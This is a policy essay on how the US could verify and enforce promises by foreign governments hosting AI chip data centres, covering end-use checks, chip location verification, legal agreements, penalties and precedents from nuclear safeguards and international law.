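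The reviews have changed laws. By FATF's count in 2022, 76% of countries had adequate rules, up from 36% in 2012, but it judged the results much weaker. Researchers who sent test emails to company-formation agents in 2020 and 2021 found no improvement in how the agents checked customers. The UAE's record is more encouraging. It spent two years on the grey list, until February 2024, and FATF credited it with a sustained increase in money-laundering investigations and prosecutions. That is a change in conduct, although FATF was judging the results of a process it ran itself.

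A review of AI hosts should therefore spend little time on statutes. Reviewers could pick 30 closed inspection files at random from Malaysia's trade ministry and ask who went, what they counted and whether the chips are still there. A team of ten could probably do this in a few weeks. Governments might review each other leniently because each expects to be reviewed in turn. FATF reduces this risk by mixing assessors from several countries and letting other members challenge a draft. No equivalent body exists for AI, but BIS could ask for such a review before it relaxed a country's licence requirements.

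### The rule-maker's own inspectors

BIS already has a small inspectorate abroad. In an *end-use check*, an official visits a foreign buyer to confirm that the buyer is keeping American goods where it promised and using them as agreed. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* records 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year. All but 54 took place after the goods shipped. Export control officers, who are BIS agents based at embassies and consulates, carried out about 88% of the checks.

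BIS had 12 export control officers in June 2025 (Axios, 2025). By July 2026 it had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65, its head told Congress (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The regional breakdown in BIS's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* covers only 11, so it is probably out of date, but it shows where BIS placed its people first.

| Region | Officers | Posts |
|---|---|---|
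| East Asia | 4 | Beijing (two), Hong Kong, Taipei |
| Europe | 3 | Frankfurt (two), Helsinki |
| Middle East and Turkey | 2 | Dubai, Istanbul |
| South Asia | 1 | New Delhi |
| South-East Asia and Australia | 1 | Singapore |
| Brazil | 0 | None |

Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* also reports that a single officer covers all of South-East Asia and Australia. That region includes all but Brazil of the five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026 for high risk of diversion.

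If about 12 officers did 88% of the checks in 2025, each did roughly 135 on average. At that rate, one officer could visit each of Malaysia's 55 working data centres once a year and have 80 visits left for other goods in the region, such as machine tools and aircraft parts. But tracing who owns a cloud customer takes much longer than confirming that a machine is in a factory.

More staff would be affordable by the industry's standards. According to Mondaq, the largest item in the BIS budget request is $151.9 million for 290 new agents and about 40 more export control officers, or roughly half a million dollars per person. The request would raise the whole enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

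The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) found problems that more staff alone would not solve. It also describes how a check should work. An analyst in the United States searches shipping records for risky exports and proposes a target. Staff notify the company or its government, and an officer visits, collects evidence and recommends one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the buyer is complying, "unfavourable" means there are signs of a breach, and "unverified" means the officer could not complete the check. A supervisor then decides the rating. After a bad rating, the analyst should put the buyer on a watch list so that the bureau examines its future licence applications more closely.

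The auditors reviewed 676 checks from 2022 and 2023 that related mainly to Russia or Belarus. Officers rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94, about one in seven, unverified. They failed to complete the unverified checks for reasons that included uncooperative buyers, restricted access and companies they could not find. BIS took more than a year to put the buyer on the watch list in 23 of the unverified cases, and in another 15 it had not done so at all. Analysts also chose targets inconsistently, with some looking back one year and others five. The auditors also examined 157 files and found that 111 lacked supporting documents.

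The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that 642 checks were made on about 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong over five years, or one for every 14,600 exports. Of these checks, 99 were still open in the case system months or years later, including 23 for which nobody had made the visit. Managers at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) learned of this from the auditors, because their software can't alert anyone to an overdue check. BIS accepted both of the audit's recommendations. A host government could still fairly object to being held to deadlines that the US government has not met itself.

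BIS also has a conflict of interest. When it lacks an officer in a country, staff of the department's trade-promotion arm sometimes do the check. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined this practice for firearms exports and found that the same official might introduce a foreign distributor to American sellers and later have to inspect that distributor. Malaysia's investment agency is in a similar position because it both tries to attract data centres and warns them about blacklisted tenants.

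The main objection to end-use checks is that they need the host's consent. An American lawmaker whose proposals Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarise complained that an agreement with China stops BIS from checking on its own terms and schedule. BIS has partly addressed this with a policy, in place since October 2022, that lets it restrict exports to a company if the company's government blocks a check for 60 days, and blacklist the company if the delay lasts another 60. Checks in China and Hong Kong then rose from 62 in the 2022 fiscal year to 238 in 2023. The end of China's pandemic restrictions must account for some of that rise. But the policy does let BIS penalise the buyer when a check is refused, even though BIS has no right to enter the building.

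### Checks built into the chip

A chip that could prove its own location would reduce the need for visits. In *ping-based location verification*, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 2 milliseconds, the signal had time to travel at most 200 km each way. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so a chip cannot seem nearer than it is. To fake a nearby location, the smuggler would have to extract the key and put it in a device near the server.

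The method should cost little, because it needs only software and some servers near the data centres. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, told Congress in March 2026 that such requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could do it. Nvidia never put this in writing, but in December 2025 it had already described an optional service that lets data centre owners track the location of their own chips. Whether companies will be required to track chips therefore seems a bigger question than whether they can.

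The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) links the bill's new urgency to an indictment the week before, which accused a Supermicro co-founder of diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to add it to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. Rehman (2026) wrote in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that it was still part of those negotiations on 18 November, and expected a final text in December.

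The bill might not lead to location checks even if it passes. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists pings as one of several acceptable mechanisms, alongside on-site audits and certificates from American companies that keep secure control of their chips. A certificate would leave the rule-maker relying on the operator's word again. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, notes that the later committee text calls for "periodic" audits and does not require them to be random. If an operator knows the date, it can move things before the auditors arrive. The Commerce Department chooses the mechanism and could presumably require surprise visits or pings, but it has up to a year after enactment to require anything.

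The security objection is that attackers could exploit whatever the manufacturer adds. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that location checks would create new weaknesses in the systems that use the chips, including those of American allies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that, under the bill's text, nobody may read it as requiring a kill switch or anything else that impairs the chip. This addresses the fear of remote shutdown, but the new software could still have bugs. However, a program that only signs random numbers gives an attacker much less to exploit than one that can switch the chip off.

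A location check, like a count of chips, can reveal smuggling but not renting. The chips that Speedmatrix allegedly ran for Alibaba were in Johor, so a ping would only have confirmed their location.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes placing a second processor beside each AI chip to check what the chip does and prove it to outsiders. Both would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure that disables the device if somebody breaks in. In principle, a device with these flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, could show that a customer had stayed below a computing limit without revealing the customer's code.

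The rule-maker would then have to trust the factory, so Aarne and Petrie apply audit methods to manufacturing. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor, and factories would send each one to a randomly chosen testing site. Customers would receive random assortments of devices, so nobody could buy up a sabotaged batch. Inspectors would also take apart about one finished device in a thousand. If an attacker slipped in 1,000 sabotaged devices, the chance of at least one being in the sample would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. With ten sabotaged devices, it would be 1%. The sampling would protect fairly well against a secret training cluster but badly against the theft of a model, since Aarne and Petrie say one compromised device may be enough for that.

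Countries might also suspect the designer of building in a backdoor. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting two guarantee processors, one from each rival bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. This might raise the cost of the security features from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, which they think would be bearable. As of late 2026, flexHEGs remain a proposal for future chips. The millions of AI chips already in data centres have no such enclosure, so a rule-maker would need another way to check them for as long as they remain useful.

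### Legal terms

Some tools need only a well-written agreement. One is an approval that expires, like those of G42 and Core42 in the UAE. The host has to show that it deserves a renewal, so the rule-maker doesn't have to prove a breach. BIS moved in this direction in September 2025, when it withdrew standing approvals from Korean-owned chip factories in China. Samsung and SK Hynix then reportedly received permission for one year at a time. Operators object that they cannot finance a building for ten years on a one-year approval. A rule-maker could compromise by renewing automatically unless an audit had found a problem. Like other threats to future shipments, expiry has little effect on a host that already has enough chips.

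With *direct reporting*, an operator sends its records to the rule-maker instead of through the host government, as operators do under Euratom. This prevents the host from delaying or editing them, but the host may find the arrangement insulting, or its law may forbid companies to hand customer data to a foreign state. The host would more easily accept identical reports sent to both governments at the same time. The rule-maker could compare these with Nvidia's sales records, and the host would know it was doing so. The additional cost would be small because operators already keep billing records, but sending a report to two governments would not make it more accurate.

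Whistleblower rewards are aimed at people who know that a report is false. In May 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026). The Act would pay people who bring BIS credible information about illegal chip exports, and New Kerala (2026) reported that it then went to the House. If the reward were 10–30% of the penalty, as in the American securities programme, an informant in the Cadence case could have received $9.5 million to $28.5 million of the $95 million BIS penalty.

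There is decent evidence that financial rewards encourage people to report wrongdoing. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found in 2010 that employees had exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where the law often rewards whistleblowers, and 14% elsewhere. Healthcare differs in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. Critics worry that rewards attract false accusations. If the programme followed the securities model, it would pay only for information that led to a penalty. A false tip would earn nothing, though somebody would still have to investigate it. A more serious problem is that American law may not protect a technician in Johor against dismissal or prosecution at home.

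Liability for false reports gives managers a reason to read what they sign. It costs almost nothing until there is a case to prosecute. Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* gives the maximum civil fine for an export violation as twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, and BIS's head of enforcement has called such penalties too low to deter. If BIS could not tie a lie to a particular transaction, the smaller figure might apply. In the earlier example, a customer with 50,000 chips brought the operator about $1.3 billion a year in revenue and about $394 million in profit, and that profit is roughly a thousand times the smaller fine. Heavy fines for honest mistakes would lead operators to report everything, as banks do. The rule-maker could avoid this by punishing only knowing or reckless falsehoods and forgiving errors that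 the operator corrected before anyone asked.

### Matching the tool to the failure

An *ignorant* host cannot recognise a violation, a *lazy* host could find one but does not try, and a *colluding* host finds one but does not report it. More training would help only the ignorant host.

| Failure | What the rule-maker might notice | Tools that address it | Tools that do little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | The host misses violations of every size, in files it has kept with care | Peer audits, joint inspections, location checks | Higher fines, whistleblower rewards |
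| Laziness | Visits are missing or late, and customer files are out of date | Back-checks, pay for accuracy, approvals that expire | Training |
| Collusion | Reports are reliable for small customers and clean for the largest | Random assignment, a common fund, direct reporting, whistleblower rewards, hardware guarantees | Reviews of the host's laws, visits arranged through the host |

The signs in the second column take a long time to appear if the rule-maker makes only 20 random visits a year and finds about one breach. The rule-maker could learn more quickly by visiting ten randomly chosen sites from among the largest and ten from among the smallest, then comparing how often the host had missed something in each group. A large difference would be a reason to suspect collusion and to stop telling the host which sites come next.

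## What happens if the host breaks its promises?

A rule-maker that catches a host hiding violations has to decide what to do while the chips are still on the host's territory. Its options depend on how the host has failed. The host might ignore customers' violations, change its laws, or seize or spy on what it hosts. It might also keep every promise but be unable to protect the data centre.

### Looking away, new laws, seizure and spying

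A host that ignores violations leaves little evidence, but a change in the law is usually easier to notice. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that local law may let a government make companies disclose data or change how they operate, and that even close allies' legal systems don't always suit American interests. In early 2025 Britain reportedly ordered Apple to give it access to users' encrypted backups worldwide. In response, Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers. A host could send a similar order to a company that stores model weights.

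No government appears to have seized a large AI data centre yet, but Russia has done something similar with aircraft. When Western sanctions forced foreign leasing companies to cancel their contracts in March 2022, Russia passed a law that let its airlines register the leased planes at home and keep flying them. The owners lost control of more than 400 aircraft, worth about $10 billion.

Spying is quicker and harder to notice. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte, which a thief could copy over a 10-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes. Because the owner would still have the model, they might never learn of the theft. Some chips are easier to steal than others. Brookings points out that chips like the H200 are portable enough to smuggle, while the much larger Cerebras WSE-3 is far harder to steal.

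### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The strikes knocked out two of Amazon's three *availability zones* in the UAE. These are groups of data centres that Amazon keeps apart so that one failure won't disable them all. The strikes disrupted about 60 services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*, and the outages affected banking and payments, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*.

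Six months later, Amazon said it could not recover data that customers had kept only in one of the UAE zones. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had moved elsewhere using backups or data they could still access. An operator's records of who used which chips could be lost in the same way, so a rule-maker that relies on them should require a copy in another country. It would also need a careful count of the wreckage, because stolen servers could otherwise be mistaken for destroyed ones.

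Neither the UAE nor Bahrain had broken a promise, so punishing them would have achieved nothing. Brookings argues that no agreement with a host can guarantee a data centre's physical safety. Reinforced buildings, jamming and air defences are expensive and may not stop a long campaign by cheap drones or an attack on the power supply. Tom's Hardware reports in *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* that the UAE is considering underground data centres. These would be safer from drones but harder for foreign inspectors to monitor by satellite.

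Another option is to limit what a host could lose or steal. Brookings suggests asking which kinds of work should go to which countries, instead of whether to build abroad at all. Companies have good reason to run finished models near their users, but training depends much less on location. They could therefore keep their most valuable unreleased models at home. Brookings plans to develop a framework for these decisions over the nine months from August 2026. (Google's charitable arm funds the project, and Google builds data centres abroad.)

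### How leverage shifts

A company can't move a finished data centre, so its bargaining position weakens once it has invested. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the *obsolescing bargain* in 1971. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout*, a law firm's note to potential clients, makes the same argument about AI. Brookings adds that if much of the American AI industry came to depend on sites abroad, host governments could exploit that dependence in a diplomatic dispute. Carrying out a threat to stop supplying those sites would then hurt American companies too.

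Chips partly reverse the shift because they age quickly. A government that seizes a copper mine can sell copper for decades, but today's best chips, if seized, would probably be far behind the leading ones within five years. The rule-maker therefore keeps some power over the host as long as the host wants newer chips.

### What is a promise worth?

Game theorists would describe this relationship as a repeated game. Each year the host can keep its promise and receive more chips, or break it for a one-time gain, *G*, and receive no more. Let *V* be the yearly value of future supply to the host. The discount factor, δ, is what a dollar next year is worth to the host today, so a factor of 0.9 means 90 cents. The host does better by keeping its promise if:

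G < Vδ + Vδ² + Vδ³ + … = Vδ / (1 − δ)

If supply is worth $2 billion a year and the discount factor is 0.9, the host would lose 2 × 0.9 / 0.1 = $18 billion by breaking its promise. If it could seize 200,000 chips worth $40,000 each, it would gain $8 billion. That is less than half of what it would lose, so the promise should hold.

However, *V* measures how much better off the host is with American chips than with the next best alternative. If rival suppliers reduce that advantage to $0.5 billion a year, the host has only $4.5 billion to lose and seizure becomes profitable. Good Chinese chips would therefore weaken promises to the United States even from countries that had never bought any.

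Other changes have a similar effect. Each row below changes one assumption in the original example.

| Change | What the host expects to lose |
|---|---|
| None | $18 billion |
| Rival suppliers cut the yearly value to $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| The host sees a 20% chance each year that supply will end whatever it does | $5.1 billion |
| The rule-maker would restore supply after two years | $3.4 billion |
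| The rule-maker has only a 20% chance of discovering the breach | $3.6 billion |

In every row except the first, the host would gain by taking the $8 billion. The rule-maker itself creates the risk that supply will end anyway. The United States announced, replaced or reversed several chip policies between January 2025 and November 2026, and a host that expects another reversal has less reason to keep its promises now. Russia's seizure of the aircraft fits the model, because sanctions had already cut off new planes and Russia had little future supply to lose.

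A ban would have to last six years to outweigh the $8 billion gain, and few governments could credibly promise to keep one in place that long. It may be easier to reduce *G* by approving chips in batches. If the first batch were 50,000 chips, the host could seize at most $2 billion worth, less than it would expect to lose in any row of the table. Later batches would add to the stock, but the older chips would lose value in the meantime. Developers who need one very large cluster would object to the wait.

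The model treats a government as one patient decision-maker. A minister who expects to lose office next year may care much less about chips in 2035, and a government at war may not care about them at all.

### Penalties and their costs

| Response | What the host loses | Cost to the rule-maker |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke or refuse licences | New chips | Its suppliers lose sales, possibly to Chinese competitors |
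| Blacklist companies | American technology, and often the confidence of lenders | Investigators must keep up with renamed firms, and innocent customers lose service |
| Impose trade penalties | Export income | Its own importers pay more, and the host may retaliate |
| Stop maintenance and spare parts | Working chips, gradually | It loses contact with engineers who know the site |
| Disable chips remotely, if they allow it | Computing power, at once | Foreign buyers may stop trusting its chips, and hackers gain a target |

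BIS can revoke a licence with little more than a decision, but this stops only new chip shipments. A blacklisting can work quickly when a company needs constant supplies. In April 2018 BIS banned American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, for breaking an earlier settlement over illegal exports. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. But its American suppliers lost a large customer, China's president intervened, and the ban ended in July after ZTE paid $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow. A data centre full of working chips could keep running much longer without new supplies.

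The American warning to countries that tolerate evasion includes trade penalties, which would affect industries well beyond data centres. Malaysia does about 13% of the world's chip packaging and testing, so restricting its exports would disrupt American electronics companies.

Withholding spare parts works slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training about 200 times in 54 days, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). If every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 8% of the chips a year. At that rate, a host with no replacements would still have more than three-quarters of its chips after three years. Russia has likewise kept most of the seized aircraft flying, partly by taking parts from other aircraft.

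Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch. A cloud company can still lock local staff out of its software, or destroy the encryption keys that make stored models readable. These measures protect the models but leave the host with usable chips. A kill switch would make seized chips worthless and so reduce *G*. But it could also reduce *V*, because buyers might prefer a supplier whose chips can't be switched off from abroad.

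### What did reporting North Korea and Iran achieve?

Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who reports it to the agency's 35-country Board of Governors. If the board agrees, it must tell the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (Findlay, 2016) shows that reporting is much less automatic in practice. Members have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance, and the board is reluctant to report a fellow member and often asks for more verification instead.

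| Case | Board finds non-compliance | Board reports it to the Security Council | New UN sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | April 1993 | April 1993 | October 2006 |
| Iran, first case | September 2005 | February 2006 | December 2006 |
| Iran, second case | June 2025 | September 2026 | None by late November 2026 |

The board acted quickly in North Korea's case. The IAEA demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites in February 1993, and North Korea refused. The board reported the refusal on 1 April. On 11 May the Security Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. According to the United Nations, 13 members voted in favour, and China and Pakistan abstained.

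The Agreed Framework of October 1994 achieved more. North Korea froze its plutonium reactors and related plants in return for fuel oil and a promise of new power reactors. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* records that inspectors stayed at the main site to monitor the freeze. In October 2002 the United States said North Korea had admitted to a uranium enrichment programme, and the consortium supplying the oil suspended deliveries. North Korea ended the freeze and ordered the inspectors out on 27 December. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February 2003, and the Council expressed "concern". The Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, more than 13 years after the first report. North Korea has since built dozens of nuclear weapons.

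The first Iranian case led to several rounds of UN sanctions, which helped bring about the 2015 nuclear deal. In the second, the board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked the next day. The board did not report Iran to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, when it voted 23 to 3 to do so, with 8 abstentions, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026). Russia and China voted against, and either can veto Security Council action.

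Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites on 19 November (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Before the attacks, it had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The IAEA cannot account for this uranium. Iran's president says the country will accept verification only as part of a diplomatic agreement (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

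The sequence has worked better with governments that wanted to settle the matter. Findlay notes that a single report was enough to resolve the cases of Romania, South Korea and Egypt. When governments were determined to resist, reporting has at most given other countries a legal basis for pressure.

BIS doesn't need anyone's vote to stop chip exports, so it can act much faster than the IAEA's board. An international AI agency that depended on the Security Council would be in a worse position, because the United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power and can veto the Council's decisions. The agency's members could agree on penalties in advance and require a vote to stop them rather than to start them. The 2015 Iran deal included such a mechanism, known as *snapback*, which Britain, France and Germany used in 2025 to restore the earlier UN sanctions. But governments still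 have to carry out an automatic penalty. China and Russia reject the legitimacy of the committee that oversees the restored sanctions and have blocked its work, according to *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026).

### What does international law ask of a host?

International law often requires states to exercise *due diligence*, which means making a serious effort to prevent harm rather than guaranteeing that none will occur. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has explained what this involves in two opinions.

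The 2011 opinion concerned mining on the deep seabed, where a company can operate only if a state sponsors it. Nauru, a small Pacific island state, had sponsored a company and worried that it would have to pay for any damage. The tribunal's seabed chamber said that a sponsor must make its "best possible efforts" to ensure that the company complies, but is not automatically responsible for every breach. The sponsor needs adequate laws and must enforce them; a contract with the company is not enough. The standard is higher for riskier activities and can become stricter as knowledge improves. It is generally the same for rich and poor states, because otherwise companies would look for sponsors with the weakest duties, much as some shipowners register their ships in countries with lax rules.

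The 2015 opinion answered questions about foreign ships fishing illegally in the waters of seven West African countries, whose fisheries commission had submitted them in 2013. The tribunal said a flag state must take the measures needed to prevent its ships from doing this, including penalties severe enough to deter them. If another country reports a violation, the flag state must investigate, act where appropriate and tell that country what it did. The tribunal also said the number of violations by a state's ships doesn't determine whether the state has breached its duty.

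By that standard, BIS should judge Malaysia by how it responds to evidence, not by how many smugglers are found there. An agreement on chips could make the duty more precise by setting a minimum number of trained inspectors and a deadline for answering each report. This would be fairer than holding the host responsible for every well-hidden violation. But a lazy host could try to meet these requirements with paperwork, so the rule-maker would still need back-checks.

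Both opinions are advisory and interpret a treaty on the sea. No equivalent treaty obliges Malaysia to enforce American export rules, and renting chips to Alibaba doesn't violate any obvious right of the United States under international law. A host state's duty is easier to establish if a customer uses data centres there to attack another country's computers. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice said that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. Governments still disagree about how far this duty binds them in cyberspace.

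*From Compute to Coercion* proposes using this duty as a basis for regulating companies that supply computing power. States would require these companies to check customers, keep records, file reports or suspend service, depending on the likely harm, what the company knew and how much control it had. The duty would remain with the state, which would meet it partly by regulating its companies. That could help with AI-enabled cyberattacks, but it would do little to help BIS stop an ordinary commercial rental.

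### When investors sue the host

A host that tightens its rules may face claims from foreign investors. Quinn Emanuel counts at least 2,608 investment agreements in force, and many let a foreign investor take a government to international arbitration over expropriation or unfair treatment. Spain has faced more than fifty claims, worth over $10 billion, after cutting payments it had promised renewable energy companies. Germany agreed to pay the Swedish energy company Vattenfall €1.425 billion after closing nuclear plants early.

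A Chinese company that owned part of a data centre in Johor might bring a claim if Malaysia forced out the centre's tenants to satisfy the United States. Malaysia could reply that it acted for security reasons, which many treaties allow. Huawei tested this kind of defence in 2022 by bringing a claim against Sweden for excluding it from 5G networks. Quinn Emanuel expects the strongest claims to arise when a government singles out foreign companies or breaks a specific written promise. Malaysia would therefore be safer with a general rule on checking customers, introduced with reasonable notice, than with a sudden ban on Chinese tenants. It could also state in new permits and tax incentives that security rules may change.

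The risk of an investor claim might discourage a host from acting even if it would eventually win, since a case can last for years and cost millions in legal fees. A rule-maker could offer to share the cost of defending measures it had requested. Quinn Emanuel, which sells advice on these claims, has an interest in stressing the danger, but its own examples show that governments often win when investors relied only on general legislation.

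The same treaties can protect an American company if a host seizes its data centre. The United States has such a treaty with Bahrain but not with the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Malaysia. To be protected in those three countries, a company might need to invest through a subsidiary in a country that has a treaty with the host, and to set this up before a dispute was foreseeable. The usual remedy is money, and governments have paid or settled in about 90% of cases with a known outcome at the World Bank's arbitration centre. But Vattenfall waited almost nine years for its settlement. An award after that long could compensate the owner of seized chips, but it would come far too late to stop the host from using them.
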